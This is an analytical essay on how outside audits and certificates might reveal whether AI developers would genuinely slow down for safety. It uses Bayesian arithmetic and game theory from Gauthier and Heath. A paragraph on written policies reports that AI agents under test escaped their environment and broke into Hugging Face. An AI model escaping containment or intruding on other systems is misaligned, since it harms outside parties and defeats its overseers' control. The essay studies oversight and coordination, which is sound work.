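# Common knowledge and private information in auditing AI developers' safety dispositions

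## What an audit of an AI developer is asked to show

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models, and an audit is an outside examination of whether it handles the risks of its systems as well as it claims. Frontier developers, whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best available, compete closely with one another. Precautions can require weeks of testing, delay a release, or keep a model off the market. A developer may accept these burdens if it can tell that its rivals accept them too, but refuse if it suspects that a rival will use the delay to pull ahead. Audits are one proposed way for developers to find out whether their rivals are taking precautions.

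Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that California enacted two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six leading companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. An auditor's findings are useful only to the extent that readers trust the auditor, and some readers may trust it more than others.

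### The parties

The developer holds most of the information, including its training records, the results of its own tests (published or not) and the minutes of meetings at which managers decided whether to release a model or wait. Outsiders would most like to know the company's safety disposition, which is harder to find in a file. This is its standing tendency to make sacrifices for safety, even when it could gain by not doing so and no one would notice. Most of the argument needs only two kinds of developer: a restrained developer, which holds back when it judges its rival to be restrained too, and a racing developer, which takes the advantage whenever it can. Actual companies lie somewhere in between and change with their managers and finances, but using two types simplifies the arithmetic, and a rival deciding whether to slow down has to make roughly the same distinction anyway.

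AI developers undergo audits and read those of their rivals. Occasionally they also evaluate each other. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have assessed the safety of each other's systems, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by researchers from more than twenty organisations. An evaluator is any person or body that judges a developer's disposition or practices for others, including rivals, commercial auditors, certifiers and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

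Governments can set the standards, accredit evaluators and punish negligent ones, but they depend on the companies for their facts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives one example of the result, which is that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address general-purpose "foundation" models. Insurers have to price the harm a developer might cause, and some have instead excluded AI-related harm from their policies. The public has the least information, though it bears much of the risk. In a spring 2026 survey reported by Jefferson Public Radio, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models.

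### Testing a model, auditing a company, issuing a certificate

An evaluator typically tests a model by giving it a series of questions or staged scenarios and analysing the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. The results hold for the conditions of the test, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make them informative about anything else. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, adds that evaluators struggle even to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure.

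An audit of a company also covers its people and procedures. Brundage and colleagues give the auditor two tasks. The first is verification, or checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in a training run. The second is to measure the company's systems and practices against a standard, which may be a law, industry practice or the company's own published policy. Both require deep access to non-public information. An auditor might read board minutes, compare computing logs with the training runs the company has declared, and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the whole company by tests of a single model. The model on sale may pass every test while the company ignores its own release rules or internally uses a riskier model that no outsider has seen.

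These terms are also used more loosely. NPR calls reviews of a company's safety protocols "evaluations" too, and *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), also from the Center for Democracy and Technology, uses "third-party AI assessment" for all of these practices.

A certificate is a public statement that a developer or a model has met some standard. Several current proposals would have private "independent verification organizations" issue certificates. A certificate's brevity spares an insurer or a rival from reading a long technical report, but it also makes the certificate weak, because the reader learns that the company passed and sees little or none of the evidence. Much of that evidence is confidential, so even a diligent reader could not check it.

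Two certificates may also reflect very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to mark the difference. At the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth, and they judge levels three and four not yet feasible. This is a problem for a rival relying on the certificate, because a racing developer that wants one has a motive to deceive, and present methods cannot rule out that it succeeded. A change to the system can also make a sound verdict misleading within days or weeks, so the same proposal would have certificates lapse automatically once their assumptions fail.

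### Why outsiders want audits

An information asymmetry exists when one side of a transaction knows something relevant to the other side's choice that the other side does not. It can do harm even if nobody lies. A careless AI developer can publish assurances similar to a careful one's without spending as much on precautions. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the careful company earns no more for its product but bears the extra cost, so the market discourages the precautions customers wanted. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to counter this by making the quality of a company's safety work visible. An insurer could offer better terms to a company with a good audit, a regulator could check compliance, and a bank or ministry buying AI software could rely on one shared assessment instead of doing its own.

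Rivals have a further reason to want audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that when only some companies undergo audits, the responsible ones bear costs that the others escape. They also argue that a lack of verified information about competitors can fuel an arms race between states, and that a neutral checker can weaken the incentive to take risks. The same reasoning applies to companies, since a developer that would slow down only if others did too first needs some assurance that they will.

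Trading safety reports would provide only part of that assurance. Kolt and colleagues propose that a developer receive other companies' reports only if it contributes its own, which gives companies a reason to join. But companies would see only each other's reports on risks, harms and safeguards. Details of current and upcoming training runs would go to government alone, so a company would not learn from the scheme whether a rival was speeding up.

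Brundage and colleagues distinguish audits that reduce uncertainty for a private decision from audits that support credible commitments between parties with little trust in each other. An insurer mostly needs the first kind. It can accept a moderately reliable certificate, at least for ordinary losses, by charging more and spreading the risk over many policies. A developer deciding whether to slow down needs the second kind, because its best choice depends on what a few rivals will do, which depends on what they expect it to do.

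### Some terms from game theory

Game theory studies choices that depend on one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game by its players (two or more), the strategies open to each, and each player's payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells David Hume's example of two farmers. Fiona and Alan grow corn that ripens at different times, Alan's first, and each will lose much of the crop without the other's help. If Fiona helps and Alan does not return the favour, she gets 0, her worst payoff, and he gets 4, his best. Both would do better by helping each other than by both refusing. But Fiona works out that Alan, with his own harvest in, would have nothing more to gain from her and would not help. So she refuses, and later he refuses too. Mutual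 refusal is an equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own, but an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The first developer to slow down is in the same position as Fiona.

Fiona's reasoning assumes she knows what Alan is like. Suppose instead that some people do return favours, and that Alan has private information: he knows whether he is one of them, and Fiona does not. His type is everything he privately knows or believes that bears on his choice, including what he believes about her beliefs. Her prior is the probability she assigns to Alan being someone who returns favours, before she has any evidence about him in particular. A reference from another neighbour would be evidence that moves her from the prior to a new probability, and a certificate is meant to do the same for a developer.

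Two further terms, mutual knowledge and common knowledge, describe what people know about each other's knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student in a class knows that the instructor, Peter, will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. His lateness is mutual knowledge because everyone knows about it. Then one student says aloud that Peter has told him he will be late again. Nobody learns anything new about Peter, but now everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. His lateness has become common knowledge. A student who would go for coffee only if others came along would have stayed seated before the remark, but might get up after it.

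Publishing a certificate is somewhat like the student's remark. Once the certificate is on a public register that everyone watches, all parties know that the developer passed, and know that the others know. But publishing the verdict does not make it common knowledge how often the certifier passes the wrong companies. The student's remark likewise settles the matter only among students who believe the speaker and think their classmates do too.

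### What a certificate is worth

Suppose that half of all developers are restrained, and that the certifier passes 90% of those. This is one part of the evaluator's reliability. The other is the share of racing developers that pass as restrained; put it at 20%. Out of 100 developers, then, 50 are restrained and 45 of them pass, while 50 are racing and 10 of them pass. Anyone who sees a certificate is looking at one of 55 companies, of which 45 are restrained. The probability that this one is restrained is

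45 / (45 + 10) = 0.82.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. The reader started with a prior of 0.5, and the certificate raised that probability considerably.

If 60% of racing developers pass and everything else stays the same, the certifier still passes 45 restrained developers but also passes 30 racing ones. The probability that a certified developer is restrained is then 45 / 75 = 0.60. If 90% of racing developers passed, the certificate would carry no information, because racing and restrained developers would pass equally often and the probability would be 0.5, the same as before the audit.

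The percentages are invented, but two sensible people could differ that much, and the certificate does not show which figure is right. One reader, impressed by the certifier's staff and access, estimates 20%. Another estimates 60% after noticing that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they judge, a conflict of interest that the California legislator Bauer-Kahan raised with Jefferson Public Radio. A third, who gives the two figures even odds, should use 40%, and gets 0.69. At most one of the three has the true rate. A misjudgement is the gap between a party's estimate and the truth, whether the estimate concerns a certifier or a developer.

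For insurers, the result is a spread of premiums. Between rival developers, certificates can fail even when neither developer has misjudged the certifier. Suppose two restrained developers each hold a certificate, and both know that the true figure is 20%. Each then gives the other a 0.82 chance of being restrained. If each will slow down only when that chance is at least 0.75, an illustrative threshold, both would slow down. But suppose each also wrongly believes that the other puts the figure at 60%. Each then expects the other to see only a 0.60 chance that it is restrained, and therefore not to slow down. Slowing down alone would only give the other developer the lead, so neither does. The certifier's reliability is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, and that is enough to make the certificates ineffective.

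The philosopher David Gauthier argued that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, provided that people can recognise each other's dispositions well enough. Joseph Heath objected in 1996 that recognition is not enough, because how well each player can detect dispositions must also be common knowledge. When auditors do the detecting, the objection raises the question of whether an audit regime may assume that all parties give the same estimate of the auditor's reliability, and know that they do.

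## What a safety disposition is and what counts as evidence of it

A safety disposition is a pattern in what a developer would do, including in situations it has never faced. A situation here consists of what the developer would give up by taking a precaution, how likely it thinks its rival is to show restraint, and how likely anyone is to notice if it skips the precaution.

Suppose a precaution costs 10 in lost profit, and skipping it costs 40 in fines and lost customers if someone notices. A racing developer takes the precaution only if skipping it would cost more on average. With a 50% chance that someone notices, skipping costs 20 on average, so the developer takes the precaution. With a 10% chance, skipping costs 4 on average, so it skips. A restrained developer decides the same way if it gives its rival less than a 0.75 chance of being restrained, the threshold in the earlier example.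 At or above that threshold, it takes the precaution whether or not anyone would notice.

| Chance it gives the rival of being restrained | Chance that someone notices | Restrained developer | Racing developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 50% | takes the precaution | takes the precaution |
| 0.82 | 10% | takes the precaution | skips it |
| 0.60 | 50% | takes the precaution | takes the precaution |
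| 0.60 | 10% | skips it | skips it |

The two types act differently only in the second row, where the rival seems trustworthy and hardly anyone is watching. Auditors have trouble observing that situation because their presence raises the chance that someone notices.

A developer's conduct so far does not settle its disposition. In an industry with little trust and little oversight, a company disposed to restraint builds up the same record as one disposed to race, and under strict oversight both build up good records.

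A written policy is a company's own account of what it would do. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a system reaches the risk level its policy calls "critical", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had when Nolan wrote. The company did pause some training and its work on the next model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. An outsider cannot tell from this whether OpenAI was following its policy or would have done the same without one.

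Technical competence is a company's ability to carry out a precaution, and alignment is whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. A careful company can produce a misaligned model because the methods for preventing misalignment are imperfect, and a reckless company can produce an aligned one by luck. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that qualified third parties test powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A rival could learn from such tests how dangerous a model is. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also wanted evaluators with employee-like access to check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, which is much closer to checking its disposition.

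### Promises that depend on other developers

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark called for systems that would let developers verify that others worldwide had really stopped or slowed. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is an explicit statement of conditional restraint, but it expresses an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. Favaro and Clark were cautious because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and a developer that carried on while others paused could take the lead. They thought one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less and mainly change who was in front.

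According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules.

In July more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They neither promised that their employers would slow down nor asked them to do so now. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination mechanisms may be needed. A public list of signatories can help establish that, but it does not show whether any particular company would keep its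 side of an agreement.

The outcome of a conditional promise depends on what the parties believe about each other. Two restrained developers that exchange such promises will both carry on, without breaking them, if each thinks there is only a 0.60 chance that the other is restrained. Beliefs about others can also support a flat refusal. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". This is a prediction about China, and we can't tell from it what the United States would do if China did pause.

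A developer that intends to keep racing can safely make the same promise, because its condition can't be met until someone can verify a slowdown. Outsiders may also suspect other motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before its June statement. But vague wording is weak evidence of bad faith. Holland & Knight warn that US antitrust law may treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, so a sincere company's lawyers would also want the promise to be vague.

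### Words, costs and access

Something a developer says or does is evidence of restraint to the extent that restrained developers would be more likely than racing ones to say or do it. Suppose 90% of restrained developers and 80% of racing ones would publicly endorse pacing. Starting from a prior of 0.5, an endorsement raises the probability that a developer is restrained only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) = 0.53. If 40% of restrained developers and 10% of racing ones would delay a major training run, a delay raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.80.

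Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November 2026, of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How much Anthropic gave up is harder to judge. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, adds that Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, though a broker also recommended them the same day. It cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, who thinks a slowdown suits the companies because each new model costs more and investors want to see a path to profit. If 30% of racing developers would delay for reasons like these, the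 probability after a delay is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.57, well below the 0.75 that a restrained rival needs.

Opening the company to inspection is harder to fake than an endorsement. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match this (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk also endorsed the call to pace the frontier but added that research itself was unlikely to slow (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*), so although all three men endorsed pacing the frontier, they did not all mean the same thing by it.

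Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Their example company uses 64% of its computing power for research on making AI more capable and 4% for other research. Under this scheme, a racing developer could still endorse pacing, but it would have to shift computing power away from capabilities research or let everyone see that it had not.

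### Hard cases

Some companies keep their commitments only when doing so requires little sacrifice, and almost any company would abandon a precaution that required enough. A description of a company's disposition therefore has to include how much it would sacrifice. A company that accepts a two-week delay may still race to avoid a six-month one. If it has kept its commitments only when little was required, a rival can't tell from that record whether it will show restraint when the stakes rise.

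It can also be hard to tell whether a developer dropped a commitment because keeping it required too great a sacrifice. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* describes how Anthropic gave up a pledge to delay risky AI. The company may have found the pledge too burdensome, but a restrained developer would also give up an unconditional pledge if it concluded that its rivals were racing. To decide between these explanations, an auditor would need to know what the managers believed about their rivals at the time, and whether they would restore the pledge if those rivals slowed down. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues in the same article that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, a developer that lobbied against binding rules helped create the distrust it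 now gives as its reason for racing, and its lobbying is part of the evidence.

When leadership or ownership changes, old evidence loses some of its value, because a disposition belongs to a company under particular people and rules. Anthropic went public eleven days before it announced its delay. Its record from before the listing is evidence about the listed company only to the extent that the same people can still make decisions like the delay and defend them to the new owners. An auditor should therefore ask who could reverse a precaution, and how quickly. A precaution is more likely to survive a change of chief executive if the company's charter requires it than if it depends on the chief executive's personal convictions.

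A sincere but incompetent developer wants to hold back but fails. On the definition used here, it is still restrained. Its rival need not fear deliberate exploitation but may still lose by relying on it, for instance if the developer fails to notice that its own agents are speeding up research during an agreed slowdown. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. This is evidence about OpenAI's control over its systems, but weak evidence about its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. An audit should therefore report competence and disposition separately. They are not wholly independent, however, because refusing year after year to pay for monitoring is a choice that reflects a company's disposition.

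Staff may also disagree among themselves. Andrew Trask compared the July signatures with headcounts from LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, along with signatories' reasons, which vary widely even within OpenAI. Leo Gao thinks survival depends on a coordinated slowdown, Dean Ball does not know whether one will ever be necessary, and a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping. A company's disposition depends on who makes its decisions, so the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who both signed, count for more than their share of the headcount. Disagreement can reassure a rival, because a company whose staff include committed objectors will find it harder to race in secret.

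### Who produced the evidence

Vojtěch Kovařík, a game theorist who works on AI evaluation, distinguishes the AI under test from whoever produced it. Testers can see how a system responds, but they cannot see the strategic reasoning or selection pressures that determined which system they were given. The developer makes the strategic choices, and may know roughly which tests to expect, train the model to do well on them, and choose which version to submit.

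Auditors who read governance records and interview staff get closer to the people who make these choices. But the people who write the records often know that an auditor will read them. Managers can decide by telephone and then minute a more respectable discussion, and the company can prepare its staff for interviews. An auditor who treats the minutes as the actual deliberation makes the same mistake as a tester who treats the model's answers as the developer's intentions.

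Auditors can learn more from evidence that would have been hard to stage, such as emails from before the company agreed to an audit, computing logs that have to match the electricity bills, or interviews with people who have left. Decisions that went against the safety team are especially useful because they show what outweighed its advice. A racing developer can still deceive the auditor, but it has to keep many more people and documents consistent, so fewer such developers should pass.

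Kovařík regards evaluation as one of several tools for cooperation, along with commitments, reputation, repeated dealings, penalties and subsidies. Its value is how much it lowers the cost of reaching a good outcome, much as inspecting a car before buying it can replace an expensive warranty. In one of his examples, Alice considers hiring Bob to deliver a package. If Bob delivers it, Alice gains 50 and Bob gains 10. If he throws it away and keeps the fee, she loses 100 and he gains 25. Bob gains 15 more by cheating, so any penalty above 15 that is certain to follow cheating makes delivery his better choice.

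Suppose Alice can penalise Bob only if an evaluator catches him. To deter him, the penalty must exceed 15 / 0.80 = 18.75 if the evaluator catches 80% of cheats, and 15 / 0.40 = 37.5 if it catches 40%. These rates match the two certifiers in the earlier example, which passed 20% and 60% of racing developers. If Bob faces no penalty when caught, even a perfect evaluator won't change his choice.

### Whether companies have dispositions at all

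If a penalty is large enough, we can predict how someone will act without knowing their character. One might argue that companies' incentives likewise explain their behavior, and that talk of dispositions adds nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but any company that slows alone risks losing to its competitors. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so the payoffs are enough to predict what self-interested players will do. New managers face the same investors and competitors as their predecessors. On this view, auditors who study a company's character are wasting their time, and governments should change the payoffs.

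This is persuasive when all the incentives point the same way, but they often conflict. A delay costs revenue, yet it may prevent an expensive accident or attract good researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Nobody can calculate exactly how the recruiting benefit compares with the loss from a month's delay, and two companies in the same market may judge it differently. The result depends on who can stop a release, what earns those people their bonuses, and whose warnings they believe. These arrangements usually last long enough to study, and a company's disposition need only mean the pattern of decisions they produce.

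To estimate that pattern, an auditor could collect past decisions in which safety and speed conflicted, and note what the developer gave up in each, what its managers believed about their rivals, and who would have noticed a lapse. The auditor would have to exclude decisions that circumstances forced, since those would have gone the same way under either disposition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its hand in ways that are not obvious.

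Suppose an auditor has ten usable decisions, and the company put safety first in eight of them. Even if the ten cases were alike and independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 44% to 97%. The auditor would also have to extrapolate to the decision a rival most wants to predict, which is whether the company would give up a lead when nobody would know, because few companies have ever had to make it.

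## How reliable detection must be before restraint pays

An auditor who judges a developer by ten past decisions will sometimes pass one that is racing as restrained. A rival that slows down because of the audit then loses ground and gets no restraint in return. But a developer that ignores all audits turns away every sincere partner, so it needs to know how many mistakes it can tolerate. The philosopher David Gauthier worked out an answer for people in chapter 6 of *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which argues that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements.

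### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier compares two kinds of people in a prisoner's dilemma. Straightforward maximisers keep an agreement only if doing so brings them the best result. Constrained maximisers keep it even when cheating would bring them more, if the others seem likely enough to keep it too. Racing developers correspond to straightforward maximisers, and restrained developers to constrained ones. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains that constrained maximisers cooperate only if they expect to do better than they would if nobody cooperated.

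Suppose a developer gets 1 if it races while its rival holds back, 2/3 if both hold back, 1/3 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If everyone's disposition were transparent, nobody would hold back for a racing developer, so it would always get 1/3. A restrained developer would get 2/3 with each restrained rival and, by racing against racing rivals, 1/3 with each of them. It would therefore do better than a racing developer if it met at least one restrained rival, and equally well otherwise. If dispositions were completely opaque, rivals would treat racing and restrained developers the same way, so a racing developer could get 1 from any rival that held back.

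Gauthier thought that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but make mistakes. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, summarises the resulting argument that real constrained maximisers are more likely to pass as such, and that those who pass get more opportunities to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate publicly before acting. But AI developers make many important decisions in private, so an outsider may need an auditor's help to see much of the deliberation.

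Restraint can fail to pay even when detection is better than guessing. Gauthier argued in 1975 that constrained maximisers must do better because they have some chance of cooperating and straightforward maximisers have none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (Heath 1996) replies that this chance must be high enough for the gains from cooperating to outweigh the losses from being exploited. If being exploited is worth 0, the chance of detecting a cheat, multiplied by the value of cooperating, must exceed the value of not cooperating. With payoffs of 2/3 for cooperating and 1/3 for not cooperating, a restrained developer would have to detect more than half of racing rivals. This calculation omits what a racing developer gains when it passes as restrained, which makes racing more attractive.

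### Comparing restraint with racing

The full comparison depends on three numbers: r, the share of developers that are restrained; p, the chance that two restrained developers recognise each other and both hold back; and q, the chance that a racing developer passes as restrained and exploits a restrained one. Assume for now that in all other encounters both sides race and each get 1/3.

A restrained developer meets another restrained one with probability r. It then gets 2/3 with probability p and 1/3 otherwise. With probability 1 − r it meets a racing developer, and gets 0 with probability q and 1/3 otherwise. Its average payoff is

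r[p(2/3) + (1 − p)(1/3)] + (1 − r)(1 − q)(1/3) = 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A racing developer gains only from restrained rivals that misjudge it. When it meets one, it gets 1 with probability q and 1/3 otherwise, and it always gets 1/3 from other racing developers. Its average payoff is

r[q + (1 − q)(1/3)] + (1 − r)(1/3) = 1/3 + 2rq/3.

Restraint pays when the first average is larger. Subtracting 1/3 from both and multiplying by 3 leaves

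rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq.

Moving the terms in q to the right gives rp > (1 + r)q, and dividing by rq gives

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If r = 0.8, p = 0.8 and q = 0.25, the ratio p/q is 3.2, which exceeds the threshold of 1 + 1/0.8 = 2.25. A restrained developer therefore does better than a racing one, averaging 0.53 compared with 0.47. With the other two numbers unchanged, this advantage would disappear if q rose above 0.36, p fell below 0.56, or the restrained share r fell below 45%.

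The threshold rises steeply when restrained developers are rare, because they then have few partners and many potential exploiters:

| Restrained share, r | Threshold for p/q | Largest tolerable q if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 6.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 11.00 | 0.07 |

Even if nearly all developers are restrained, p must be more than twice q for restraint to pay. The certifier in the earlier example passes 90% of restrained developers. If its mistakes about different developers are independent, two restrained developers both pass 81% of the time, so p = 0.81. Half of the developers in that example were restrained, so p/q must exceed 3. If 20% of racing developers pass, the ratio is about 4 and restraint pays. If 60% pass, the ratio is 1.35, which is too low for any population, even though a certificate would still raise the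 probability that its holder is restrained from 0.5 to 0.60.

The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Keep 1 and 0 for the exploiter and its victim, and write c for joint restraint and d for joint racing. The same steps give

p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + [(1 − r)/r] × d/(c − d).

The first term is the gain from exploiting a rival relative to the gain from joint restraint. The second is the loss from being exploited relative to the gain from joint restraint, weighted by the odds of meeting a racing developer. If joint restraint were worth 1/2 instead of 2/3, the threshold in the running example would double from 2.25 to 4.5, and the evaluator would no longer be good enough. A developer that expects to gain little from joint restraint therefore needs a much better auditor.

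### Accidents and stricter standards

One restrained developer may also misjudge another. If A recognises that B is restrained but B mistakes A for a racing developer, A holds back while B races, unintentionally exploiting A. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for this accidental exploitation.

Suppose each developer recognises a restrained rival 90% of the time, independently of the other. Both do so in 81% of encounters, only one in 18%, and neither in 1%. When only one does, the other races by mistake and gets 1, while its victim gets 0. Their average of 1/2 is more than the 1/3 assumed so far, so the average payoff between restrained developers rises from 0.60 to 0.63, and these accidents slightly favour restraint. If the victim lost 1 instead of getting 0, the accidents would count against restraint. A victim that cannot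 distinguish an accident from deliberate racing may also stop trusting a sincere partner.

Public certificates can prevent this kind of accident. If A fails its audit and the result is public, A knows that B has seen it and will probably race, so A races as well.

Franssen also discusses limits on the values that the measures of translucency can take. One reason for such limits is that p and q usually come from the same test. If an evaluator passes everyone, p and q both equal 1, and their ratio is 1, below the minimum of 2. Failing more racing developers usually means failing more restrained ones too. Suppose a stricter standard reduces the share of racing developers that pass from 25% to 15%, but also reduces the share of restrained ones from 90% to 70%. Then p falls from 0.81 to 0.49 and the ratio rises only from 3.24 to 3.27, so the auditor would look much more rigorous but give developers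 little more reason for restraint.

### When rivals choose too

So far r has been fixed for the population. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (1993) says that Gauthier has individuals choose their own disposition while taking everyone else's as fixed, and asks what happens if the others' dispositions are not independent of theirs. Mintoff thinks Gauthier is inconsistent in treating people's dispositions as fixed but their actions as responses to one another.

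Franssen concludes that the argument works only for a single actor who joins a population of people following simple rules. If two rational actors face each other, both will choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions. This is a serious problem for applying the argument to AI, where a few frontier developers watch one another closely and any of them could change course.

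The running example shows part of the difficulty. Suppose two developers each choose a disposition, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.25 as before. The table gives the average payoff to the developer choosing a row:

| | Rival chooses restraint | Rival chooses racing |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Racing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Each developer does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one in which both show restraint and one in which both race. A developer should choose restraint only if it thinks its rival is at least 45% likely to do the same. The evaluator is reliable enough to make joint restraint stable, but not to bring it about if both developers start out believing the likelihood is below 45%.

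With three or more developers, some may still be able to cooperate even if one races. Sobel constructs a three-person prisoner's dilemma with two constrained maximisers, Row and Column, and a straightforward maximiser called Level. Row gets 3 by cooperating with Column while Level cheats. If Row became a straightforward maximiser, Column would stop cooperating and Row would get only 2. Two developers might likewise gain from slowing down together while a third races, if their joint restraint benefits them enough and each would notice the other's defection.

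Recognising each other may still not be enough for cooperation. Mintoff points out that two people may each be willing to cooperate if they expect the other to, and know this about each other, yet have no reason to expect cooperation, so each waits for the other. Restrained developers, as defined so far, avoid this problem because they respond to the rival's disposition instead of its expected action. But the definition is circular, since an auditor would have to know what restraint is before checking whether a company responds to it.

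The philosopher Richmond Campbell, whose solution Mintoff discusses, looks for a different trait that constrained maximisers share, such as readiness to return cooperation when the other person has moved first. An auditor could investigate whether a company would slow down after a rival had verifiably done so. Koons defends another circular definition, of people who cooperate only on fair terms and only with others like themselves, by building it up in steps. The definition starts with people who insist on fair terms, then adds people who deal only with those people, and so on. This removes the circularity but would be hard to audit, because the evaluator would have to find out how a company responds to its rivals' attitudes to their own rivals.

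### Heath's objection

In a note to the same article, Heath argues that Gauthier's condition is "far more demanding than Gauthier suggests". Without common knowledge of how effective each player's detection is, the choice has no solution. Heath says the reason becomes clear once we put the game in Bayesian form, a method the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967–68.

In that form the game is a tree. Chance first decides whether each developer is restrained or racing. Each developer then receives a verdict on the other's disposition that is correct with some probability, and chooses whether to hold back knowing only that verdict and its own disposition. The players work out their best choices from the probabilities in the tree, which include the effectiveness of each player's detection. The standard solution assumes that they all use the same tree and know that they do.

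To see why this matters, suppose A is restrained and has just received a favourable verdict on B. By Gauthier's test, A should hold back if doing so promises more than the 1/3 from joint racing. It gets 2/3 if B holds back and 0 if B races, so the chance that B holds back must exceed one half. (The earlier threshold of 0.75 was for the chance that the rival is restrained. The two agree if restrained rivals hold back two-thirds of the time.)

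Suppose 80% of developers are restrained, and A's evaluator passes 90% of restrained developers and 25% of racing ones. If it passes B, the probability that B is restrained is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.05) = 0.94. But B will hold back only if its own evaluator passes A. If A thinks B's evaluator passes 90% of restrained developers, A puts the chance that B holds back at 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.84, and A holds back. If A thinks the figure is 50%, the chance is 0.47, and A races despite being 94% sure that B is restrained.

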